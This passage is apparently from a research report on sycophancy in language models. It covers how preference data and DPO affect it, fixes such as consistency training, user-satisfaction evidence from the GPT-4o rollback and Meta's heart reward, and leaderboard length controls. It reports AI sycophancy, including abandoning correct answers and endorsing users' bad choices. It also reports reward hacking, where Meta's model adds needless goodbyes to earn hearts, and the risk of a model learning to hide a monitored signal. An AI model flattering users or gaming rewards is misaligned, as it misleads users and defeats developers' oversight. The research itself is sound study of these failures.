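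The ratio also predicts the results imperfectly. Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, so choosing its answers should have lowered the rate a little. Instead the rate doubled to 24.5%, and it fell to 6.6% when the labels were reversed. A difference in size or ability between the models that wrote the answers may also matter, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the smaller Olmo 2 model is the more sycophantic one and choosing its answers gave the higher rate. The data cannot separate these effects well because they cover only three model families and list one trained model for each pairing.

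The result was similar in a second model family. Tulu 3's developers had a GPT model judge answers from a varied pool, and Tulu 3's rate of giving in fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs that set a large model's answer against a small model's, the rate rose to 27.0%. They suggest using answers from models with similar rates of sycophancy, which could mean letting a judge choose from a large pool. But the judged half of Olmo 3's data still raised the rate from 12.5% to 21.1%. Judges prefer answers from capable models, which tend to be more sycophantic.

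### Why another team found almost no rise

Yang and colleagues tested the same Olmo 3 models and found that DPO raised sycophancy on factual questions by 3.3 points, compared with 19.1 points in the MMLU test. Both tests measured how often a model abandons a correct answer, but in different ways.

| | MMLU test (Blank and colleagues) | SycEval test (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all 49 models got right | 500 math and 500 medical questions, scored where the tested model was right at first |
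| Pushback | Says the answer is wrong or questions it, without naming another | Always names a wrong answer, sometimes with an invented explanation or paper |
| Timing | After the model answers | After the model answers, or in advance with the question |
| Answer format | A single letter | Free text, up to 756 tokens |
| Scoring | A program reads the letter | An AI judge compares the answer with a reference |
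| Olmo 3, SFT to DPO | 12.5% to 31.6% | 60.5% to 63.8% |
| Tulu 3, SFT to DPO | 11.4% to 7.0% | 50.9% to 45.1% |

Differences in the pushback probably explain most of the disagreement. On the six objections that name a wrong answer, which are closest to SycEval's, Blank and colleagues found no rise either. Olmo 3 gave in to these 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, so there was little room for an increase.

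A similar limit may have affected part of SycEval. On medical questions, Olmo 3 started at 86.7% and fell to 82.2%. On math, it rose from 46.9% to 53.5%, a larger increase than the combined figure suggests but still much smaller than the increase on MMLU. The answer format may explain some of the remaining difference, because a model that writes out its reasoning can rework a math problem and find that it was right, which it can't do if it must reply with one letter. Nobody has tested both kinds of pushback with both answer formats, so the size of each effect is unknown.

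Both teams found a fall of about 5 points for Tulu 3. The Tulu 3 model that Blank and colleagues retrained on large-versus-small pairs also fits this account. It gave in to plain objections far more often than the official model (27.0% against 7.0%), but no more often when the user named a wrong answer (59.7% against 61.2%). These pairs seem to teach a model to abandon its answer when told it is wrong, but they don't seem to make it more willing to adopt an answer the user supplies.

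Yang and colleagues found that SFT models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training, but for Olmo 3 and plain objections, the figure is 40%. A developer who tested only with SycEval would see little reason to change the preference data, while one who tested only with plain objections would see a large problem in it.

### Searching for the pairs responsible

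If a small group of pairs caused the rise, a developer could delete them and keep the rest. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) developed a method for finding such pairs, probe-based data attribution, which compares what a behavior looks like inside the model with what each training pair looks like.

1. Give the test questions to the model from before DPO and the model from after it, and let each write its own answers. Record each model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at a given layer, and average them over each answer. Subtract the "before" average from the "after" average, then average the differences over all questions. The result is a direction that represents the change in behavior.
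2. Run both answers of every training pair through the model from before DPO. Subtract the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. This gives a direction for each pair.
3. Measure how closely each pair's direction matches the behavior's direction, and rank the pairs by the result.
4. Remove the highest-ranked pairs, repeat DPO on the rest and test the new model.

In symbols, the score for pair $d$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

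$$s_d = \frac{v_{\text{behavior}} \cdot v_d}{\|v_{\text{behavior}}\|\,\|v_d\|}$$

A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, and a score near 0 means they have almost nothing in common.

Xiao and Aranguri tried to reduce distractor-triggered compliance, in which a model carries out a harmful request when it comes with an unrelated instruction. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced this behavior by 63%, more than they achieved with an AI judge or with methods that trace each example's effect on the model's weights.

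Blank and colleagues applied the same method to sycophancy in Olmo 3. They removed up to 60,000 pairs from a dataset of about 260,000, but the trained model remained about as sycophantic as before. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a November 2026 study from the AI company Goodfire, also reports that data-only methods failed to control this kind of sycophancy.

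The method probably worked on compliance because some pairs teach it directly, with a chosen answer that carries out a harmful request and a rejected one that refuses. The difference between the two answers resembles the behavior itself, so these pairs should rank near the top, and removing them removes most of the training toward compliance. No such pairs explain the sycophancy in Olmo 3. If every pair makes the model slightly more likely to give in, and all by the same amount, then any ranking is close to arbitrary, and deleting 60,000 of the 260,000 pairs removes less than a quarter of the total effect.

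The search may have failed because the method picked the wrong direction, but two further experiments support the idea that the signal is spread out. In the first, Blank and colleagues trained models on random samples of the large-versus-small pairs. The models gave in 14.3% of the time with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000, 31.1% with 75,000 and 33.0% with 100,000. A random 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO model. Sycophancy also grew roughly in step with how well the model learned to prefer the chosen answers, so removing enough data to prevent it would also remove most of what DPO was supposed to teach.

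In the second experiment, they tried to find the *most* sycophantic pairs. They instructed the model to yield to social pressure and measured how much this raised the probability of each chosen answer compared with the rejected one. They then trained on the 25,000 pairs with the largest effect. With Olmo 3's normal settings, the trained model was no more sycophantic than one trained on 25,000 random pairs, and with more aggressive settings the difference was under 3 points. Training on pairs selected the same way from an older preference dataset did increase sycophancy, so the selection method can work.

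### Pairs that reward standing firm

A developer can write new preference pairs that teach the desired behavior instead of removing existing ones. *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version of this idea, which used SFT on synthetic examples where the right answer doesn't depend on what the user believes. Later teams turned such examples into preference pairs, with the non-sycophantic answer as the chosen one and the sycophantic answer as the rejected one.

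Preference data meant to reduce sycophancy could teach a model to disagree with everyone. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a dataset that guards against this. Each trivia question yields two prompts, one from a user who believes the right answer and one from a user who believes a wrong answer. The chosen reply agrees with the first user and corrects the second, so a model that always disagrees would get half of the pairs wrong. The dataset has 1,000 training pairs and a control version in which the chosen and rejected labels are shuffled. The paper used the trained models to study how sycophancy works inside them and did not tune the training to minimize it.

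A model should agree with users who are right from the start, but it should also change its mind when a user brings evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured this separately, using questions on common misconceptions, obscure facts, fact-checking and math. When a model answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked if it was sure. The yielding rate is the share of these cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer. When a model answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note with relevant evidence. The updating rate is the share of these cases in which the model then got the answer right.

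The researchers built two kinds of preference pairs from each model's own replies: "anti-pressure" pairs, which reward keeping a correct answer, and "updating" pairs, which reward accepting good evidence. They used DPO to train models on each kind alone and on both together. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, over the four sets of held-out questions for three of the four models tested. The starting rates come from a separate set of questions.

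| Model | Yielding before DPO | Yielding, anti-pressure pairs | Updating, anti-pressure pairs | Yielding, both kinds | Updating, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | −31.8 | −15.6 | −20.8 | +8.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | −17.0 | −2.4 | −12.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | +11.1 | +1.7 | +8.0 | +2.0 |

The anti-pressure pairs made Llama much less likely to yield, but also much less likely to accept evidence. On the fact-checking questions, its yielding rate fell by 32.9 points and its updating rate by 53.7. It had learned to stick to its answer more than to tell good reasons from bad ones. Its accuracy on those questions fell by 7.1 points even when no user pushed back. The fourth model, Llama 3.2 3B, yielded less on all four sets of questions, but its updating got worse on three.

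Training on both kinds of pair worked better. For Llama 3.1 8B, it kept about two-thirds of the reduction in yielding, and updating increased instead of decreasing. Those results are averages, though, and on math the same model yielded 11.1 points more often after joint training. Joint training failed to improve both behaviors at once on at least one set of questions for every model, and on three of the four for Qwen3.

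Qwen3 became more sycophantic whichever pairs it learned from. Ma and colleagues note that it rarely gave in before training and already accepted evidence often, so it had less room to improve. That could explain a small improvement, but not an 11-point rise in sycophancy. A control with shuffled labels would help show whether DPO itself caused the rise. Whatever the cause, pairs that help a very sycophantic model can harm one that was already fairly resistant.

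Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off with SFT as with DPO when they trained on the chosen replies alone, much as Wei and colleagues had done. They also found that many of the same components inside the models drive both yielding to pressure and updating on evidence. If the two responses share most of their components, training that weakens one will tend to weaken the other.

A developer should therefore include both kinds of pair and test both whether the model yields to pressure and whether it accepts evidence. The anti-pressure version of Llama 3.1 had become much worse at accepting evidence, yet it would look better than the jointly trained version on a test of yielding alone.

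### Flattery and bad advice

The experiments so far all concern factual questions with known answers, and a model that sticks to correct answers may still flatter users or endorse their bad decisions. In both teams' tests, DPO made Tulu 3 less likely to abandon correct answers, but in Yang and colleagues' results it also made the model side with users' opinions more often.

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a preference-data fix for sycophancy in personal advice. For each training question, an AI judge classified a human reply and ten candidate answers from Qwen3 8B by whether they endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do. The researchers inferred preferences from the human replies and trained Qwen3 on those preferences with DPO.

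During training, the model increasingly favored the chosen answers over the rejected ones, as intended. On new open-ended questions, however, it still did not endorse users' actions at the target rate. A developer who checked only the training statistics would have thought the fix had worked. The researchers used this model as a baseline for their own method, which builds preference pairs by simulating the views of different people with a stake in the situation.

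Sycophancy is harder to correct in advice than in trivia because advice often has no reference answer. A person who asks whether to quit a job might need encouragement or a warning, depending on details that the question leaves out. Always rewarding disagreement would make the advice worse in many of these cases, so each preference pair has to reflect a judgment about the specific case.

### Leaving the pairs alone

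Since the sycophancy signal in Olmo 3 seems to run through the whole dataset, changing the training may be easier than changing the pairs. The Goodfire study adds a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\nu(z, v)^2\big]$$

Here $z$ is the model's internal representation of an example and $v$ is the direction in it that corresponds to sycophancy. The term $\nu(z,v)$ measures how much the model's preference for the chosen answer depends on that direction, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model may still represent that an answer is sycophantic, but it is penalized if this affects which answer it prefers. This is similar to *BiasReducer*'s edit of a finished reward model, except that it applies during training.

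This penalty reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data, and it preserved the models' general abilities. Training against an internal signal can teach a model to hide what the signal measures, which would make later checks misleading. The researchers tested for this and could still detect sycophancy inside the trained models after refitting their detector.

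On-policy consistency training does without preference pairs altogether. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, start from pairs of *prompts*. One is a plain multiple-choice question, and the other is the same question with a remark from the user in favor of a wrong answer. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees the plain question. The model in training, the student, sees the version with the remark and writes an answer. For each token $y_t$ of that answer, the method calculates

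$$\delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid \text{question with remark}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid \text{plain question})$$

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens written so far. Training lowers the average of this difference, which makes the student answer as if the remark were not there.

Suppose the user's remark favors answer C, and the student gives C a probability of 60% while the teacher gives it 10%. If the student writes C, the difference in log probability is ln(0.6/0.1), or about 1.8, so training makes C less likely. If the student gives the correct answer, D, a probability of 30% and the teacher gives it 80%, the difference is about −1.0, so training makes D more likely. Nobody has to label either answer, because the standard is the model's own behavior without the remark.

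Han and colleagues compared this method with SFT on the teacher's answers to the plain questions. They trained on 14,222 pairs of prompts (only 12,266 for SFT on gpt-oss-20b) and tested on 6,000 new pairs. The table shows how many percentage points more often a model picked the wrong answer when the user suggested it.

| Model | Before training | SFT | On-policy consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
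| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron 30B | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

Consistency training removed about three-quarters of the effect of the user's remark in each model, while SFT removed between a third and a half. Accuracy on the plain questions barely changed. Consistency training also harmed other abilities less than SFT did. SFT lowered gpt-oss-20b's scores on three tests of science, instruction following and math by 15 to 35 points, while consistency training kept them within about 7 points of the original.

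Han and colleagues suggest that SFT does worse because it trains on a fixed set of answers, which a model can partly memorize. In the new method, the student learns from answers it writes during training, including its current mistakes. This takes more computing power because the student must write several new answers to every prompt.

The teacher also limits the method, because the student learns to repeat any mistake the teacher makes without prompting from the user. Some sycophantic situations also have no obvious plain version. A developer can delete "I think the answer is C" from a trivia question, but a request for feedback on a poem has to include the poem.

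Han and colleagues did not compare the method with DPO, so it is unclear whether it would work better than well-designed preference pairs. Every remark in their training and test data favored a wrong answer, so a model that ignored users would have scored very well. The same training could teach a model to dismiss a user who is right, as Ma and colleagues found with models trained on anti-pressure pairs. Their test with reference notes would be a good way to check for this.

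## Are users more satisfied with models trained on corrected feedback?

No company appears to have published a direct comparison of user satisfaction between a chatbot trained on the original preference data and the same chatbot trained on corrected data, with different users assigned to each. The closest evidence comes from a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, a live experiment at Meta, and studies of how people react to flattering chatbots. It suggests that successfully fixing sycophancy could lower the scores that companies use to measure satisfaction.

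### Four meanings of satisfaction

Companies and researchers can measure satisfaction in at least four ways.

- Users choose between two answers shown side by side. This is the same judgment that produces a preference pair, so it probably has the same biases.
- Users react to a single answer, for example with a thumbs-up. Few people bother. On Meta's chatbot, about one message in a thousand gets a heart.
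- Users keep coming back. Return rates include people who never click on anything, but people may return out of habit or loneliness as well as because the answers were good.
- Users judge later whether the answer helped. Someone who asked for advice about a quarrel knows more a month afterwards than at the end of the chat. This is closest to what a developer should want to improve, but it means contacting people again, and some never find out that an answer was wrong.

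Choices, reactions and return visits are easy to collect, and OpenAI relied on them in 2025 when it tested new versions of ChatGPT on small groups of users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures, but does not mention users' later judgments.

Different measures can give different results. Wen and colleagues found that evaluators approved more answers after training even though no more of the answers were correct. Lee's (2026) Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes a similar split in an experiment by Hall and Hart, who had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Participants had more fun with the chatbot that validated their views and were more willing to use it again, but those whose chatbot challenged their views felt they had learned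 more and wrote longer, more thoughtful replies. The third chatbot, a popular model with its default settings, had about the same effect as the validating one. Participants judged for themselves how much they had learned, so the experiment does not show which chatbot helped them more in the end.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. One of several changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

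The new version did well in automated tests, and the users who tried it liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Either way, OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable user trial and released the update.

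The rollout finished on April 25, and complaints about flattery began right away. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday night, OpenAI had changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. That version was also somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too flattering.

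The episode does not prove that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and it did not publish a comparison that isolates the effect of the ratings. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. How the average user felt is also unclear, because the people who complained in public may have differed from those in the trial. Or people may enjoy one flattering answer but tire of them over a week. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), lends some support to this explanation by attributing the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

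Between them, the two accounts promise a long list of changes, most of which leave the training data alone.

| Promised change | What it affects |
|---|---|
| Collect and use feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily | Training data and rewards |
| Refine training to steer the model away from sycophancy | Training method |
| Revise system prompts and offer a choice of personalities | The product |
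| Add sycophancy tests and improve user trials | Testing |
| Let volunteers try some models before release | Testing |
| Give more weight to hands-on testers' impressions | Release decisions |
| Let behavior problems block a launch even if user trials look good | Release decisions |

The promise about feedback appeared in the first account. The longer one, published on May 2, deals almost entirely with testing and release.

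OpenAI did not explain how it would measure long-term satisfaction. Return visits are an obvious measure, but tracking them might not have prevented the problem, because the withdrawn version had also done well on that measure. Frequent use is not clear evidence of benefit either. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Distress may have led people to use it more, but even then, a return visit would be weak evidence of whether the last conversation helped.

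### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a more controlled test, run at Meta, of training on users' reactions. The researchers took a million messages from the company's chatbot, some of which had received a "love" reaction (a heart), and trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get one. They then used this model, together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to train a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters.

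They made three versions that differed only in the weight on the heart reward (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. They randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness figures below come from the helpfulness reward model, not from users.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million prompts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
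|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,100 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The increase in "bye" is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the job better. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, sometimes in several replies in a row. Per million replies, it said goodbye roughly 20,000 more times than the baseline and received 280 more hearts. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and their safety scores fell.

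The models' tone became more cheerful, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Length doesn't explain the gains, because average length changed by no more than 2%.

Before this training, the reward model had predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier models, none of them trained directly on hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. The policy still exploited the link between hearts and goodbyes once it was trained directly to maximize the reward.

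Han and colleagues also tried correcting the feedback data. Their reward model penalized proper refusals, because users seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering misleading examples out of the reward model's training data reduced this bias only slightly, so the researchers left most of the data unchanged and relied on the safety reward to compensate. The live test therefore compared different weights on the users' signal rather than corrected and uncorrected versions of it.

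Even so, the table suggests how removing a biased signal might look to a company. Going from the aggressive version to the baseline would cut hearts by 22%, but it would also raise the helpfulness score and remove most of the unnecessary goodbyes. A manager who saw only the hearts would conclude that the model had become worse.

The 28% gain is too large to be chance, but the 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent. If a few users gave many of the hearts, the true uncertainty is larger.

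The gain in hearts is also weak evidence about continued use. In separate data, users whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That is a correlation, and 10 points is a very large difference when the average rate is 0.1%. The aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 points. If both figures count hearts per message and the relationship were causal, that increase would raise those odds by about 0.02%.

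### Answers that people like and that leave them worse off

The best evidence on why users reward sycophancy comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized that person's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was built not to.

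The table shows the effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the critical ones.

| Outcome | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the real-conflict experiment and one of the others, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. When participants wrote a message to the other person, 75% of those who had read critical replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

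Asking users whether an answer was honest might not reveal sycophancy, because participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and machine-like. The style made no significant difference to rated quality or to willingness to use the chatbot again, so a developer cannot assume that a friendlier tone would make up for a model agreeing with users less.

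A data fix may not produce effects as large as these. The experiments compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. A good fix would make a model more critical only when criticism is justified, so it should reduce satisfaction less than switching from endorsement to disapproval did in these experiments. The researchers also measured participants' stated intention to return, and did not follow up to see whether they came back or repaired their relationships. Still, the results show that people can prefer the answer that makes them less likely to repair a relationship, so a useful correction could lower their ratings.

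### How a successful fix could lose a user test

Suppose a company compares a corrected model with the original by letting users choose between their answers. Let $q$ be the share of conversations in which the user is wrong about something important, $a$ the corrected model's win rate in those conversations, and $b$ its win rate in all the others. Its overall win rate is

$$W = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

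Suppose users are wrong in 10% of conversations, and the original model agrees with them while the corrected one doesn't. If users pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, close to the 59% that Bhattacharjee and colleagues found in Arena votes, the corrected model's win rate in those conversations, $a$, is 40%. If the models are otherwise equally good, its win rate in the rest, $b$, is 50%. The corrected model then wins 49% of comparisons overall, so the company sees a small loss even though the fix worked as intended.

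A fix that left sycophancy unchanged and made every other answer slightly worse, with $a$ at 50% and $b$ at 48.9%, would also give a total of 49%. A company needs to look at the two groups of conversations separately to tell these cases apart. A good correction should lower ratings mainly where the user is wrong. If ratings also fall where the user is right, the model may have become cold or argumentative.

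The conflict arises only for habits that users like. If people find padded answers tiresome, a length fix could raise satisfaction by all four measures. The length experiments described earlier can't show whether it would, because they mostly used AI judges to compare answers.

User tests can also bring sycophancy back after a company has corrected its preference data, if the company uses them to decide which model to release. For the April update, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and tested a handful with good test scores on users. Choosing the users' favorite is a form of best-of-n selection, with people in place of the reward model. If five versions are equally good but differ slightly in how much they flatter, even a slight user preference for flattery will make the most flattering one win a large enough trial.

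### What happened when OpenAI reduced sycophancy

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a large reduction in sycophancy in a widely used product. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports early measurements from live use and the results of an offline test on a fixed set of conversations.

| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Sycophancy in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
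|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, main version | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | – |

OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations like those in ordinary use, then used the scores as a reward in training. It did not attribute the reduction in sycophancy to corrected preference pairs. Its method changes the reward directly, much like the penalty on agreement proposed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the reduction came from the new reward. If OpenAI used similar scores for training and testing, both may miss the same forms of sycophancy.

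The system card gives no satisfaction figures alongside these results, and other evidence is mixed. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure from competitors, so slower growth would not have proved that users missed the flattery.

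The complaints resurfaced when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported a revolt among GPT-4o's remaining users, partly over the comparatively cold personality of GPT-5.2. These users made up about 0.1% of the total, or perhaps 100,000 people a day. Their strong attachment doesn't show what most users preferred. Their small number doesn't show it either, since many people use whatever a product offers by default.

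Anthropic studied real conversations in which people sought personal guidance from its Claude models. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These are absolute rates from Anthropic's own classifier, while OpenAI reported a relative decline, so the figures can't be used to rank the two companies' models.

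Anthropic then built a training exercise from the patterns it had found. Claude writes two responses to an invented relationship problem, and another copy of Claude grades them against Anthropic's written principles, called its constitution. This is closer to a preference-data fix than OpenAI's method because it adds new judgments that do not depend on whether a user liked the answer. Anthropic tested the result by giving newer models parts of real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic. Users had shared the conversations through a feedback button, so they may not be typical.

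Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes sycophancy as "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but notes a reservation about "wet blanket" responses. Users would probably notice this kind of overcorrection, but a test that counted only flattery would miss it.

### What a live test would need

Meta's experiment comes closest to the missing test, and a company could adapt its design for a matched comparison of models trained on original and corrected pairs. The company would assign each user, rather than each prompt, to one of the models, because continued use and later judgments are measured per person. It would also have to set its criteria for success in advance, since a drop in thumbs-up ratings could count for or against the correction.

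Measuring satisfaction by reactions would require a very large trial. If users heart 0.1% of messages, the trial needs about six million prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% drop in that rate, and more if some users give many of the hearts. Side-by-side choices need fewer people, but a one-point difference like the one in the example is still only two standard errors after 10,000 comparisons.

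Researchers could collect later judgments from a much smaller group. They could repeat the real-conflict experiment with the two trained models, then ask participants a month later whether they had apologized, whether the relationship had improved, and whether they still thought the advice was good. University researchers could do this without access to a company's users by using open models such as Olmo 3, whose preference data are public.

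## Did leaderboard corrections for length and style change the models?

Leaderboard operators found the same biases as the people who train models, but they corrected the published scores rather than the training data. Since 2024, AlpacaEval has reported win rates adjusted for length, and Arena has offered rankings adjusted for length and formatting. These adjustments don't change the models' answers, but they could affect later models if developers train for the adjusted score or use it to choose which version to release. There is good evidence that developers train for leaderboards, but it is much harder to show that the corrections changed how they train.

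### How AlpacaEval adjusts for length

AlpacaEval has an AI judge compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. The judge tends to favor longer answers, so a model could raise its win rate just by writing more. Dubois and colleagues dealt with this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by fitting a regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}\right) + \psi\, d_x\right)$$

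Here $\theta$ is the model's strength compared with the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the judge's choices for this model. The tanh function flattens out at high values, so the length term is nearly the same for a very long answer and an enormous one. The last term adjusts for the difficulty $d_x$ of each prompt.

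To get the length-controlled win rate, the benchmark sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all the prompts.

Correcting for length raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. But Arena's voters also favor long answers, and Arena had not yet introduced its own length adjustment, so the closer agreement doesn't prove that the new score measures quality alone.

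### Style control on Arena

Arena followed in August 2024 with style control, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. The ordinary Arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, with one strength for each AI model. Style control adds four terms to the same regression on the same votes:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\left(s_A - s_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k = \frac{f_k(A) - f_k(B)}{f_k(A) + f_k(B)}$$

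The strengths of the two models are $s_A$ and $s_B$. The features $f_k$ are the numbers of tokens, headers, bold elements and lists in an answer, and each coefficient $\gamma_k$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The regression estimates the strengths and coefficients together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

Dividing by the sum expresses the length difference relative to the answers' combined length. A 20-token difference gives a $z$ of about 0.02 when the answers are 520 and 500 tokens long, but about 0.33 when they are 40 and 20 tokens long.

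Suppose that model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, with answers of 800 tokens against 400. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. The normalized length difference is 400/1,200, or 0.33. If the coefficient for length is 0.6 and the answers have the same formatting, length accounts for 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 of those log-odds. Subtracting it leaves 0.21, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. On Arena's scale, A's lead falls from about 70 points to 36, although neither model's answers have changed.

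The 0.6 is made up, and it isn't comparable with Arena's published coefficients because Arena rescales each $z$ before fitting the regression. The original post by LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran Arena at the time, shows this rescaling.

In the 2024 rankings, style control moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, two small models that had ranked surprisingly high, below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On Arena's harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. Length had by far the largest effect of the four features.

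Scale AI, a data-labeling company, built similar controls into its own leaderboard, described in *SEAL Showdown* (2025). People using the company's chat application occasionally choose between two answers in the middle of a conversation. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. The table shows how the controls changed the ranks of some of the 13 models. Models share a rank when their scores are too close to separate.

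| Model | No controls | Length only | Formatting only | All controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and lost the most from the length control. OpenAI's o3 often answered in plain text without Markdown, and it rose four places when the regression controlled for formatting.

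### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, Arena, then called LMArena, added tone to the regression and named the extended version "sentiment control" in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A Gemini model sorted each chatbot's replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and a program counted emoji. The table gives the coefficients with and without length and formatting in the regression.

| Feature | All features | Tone and emoji only |
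|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | – |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
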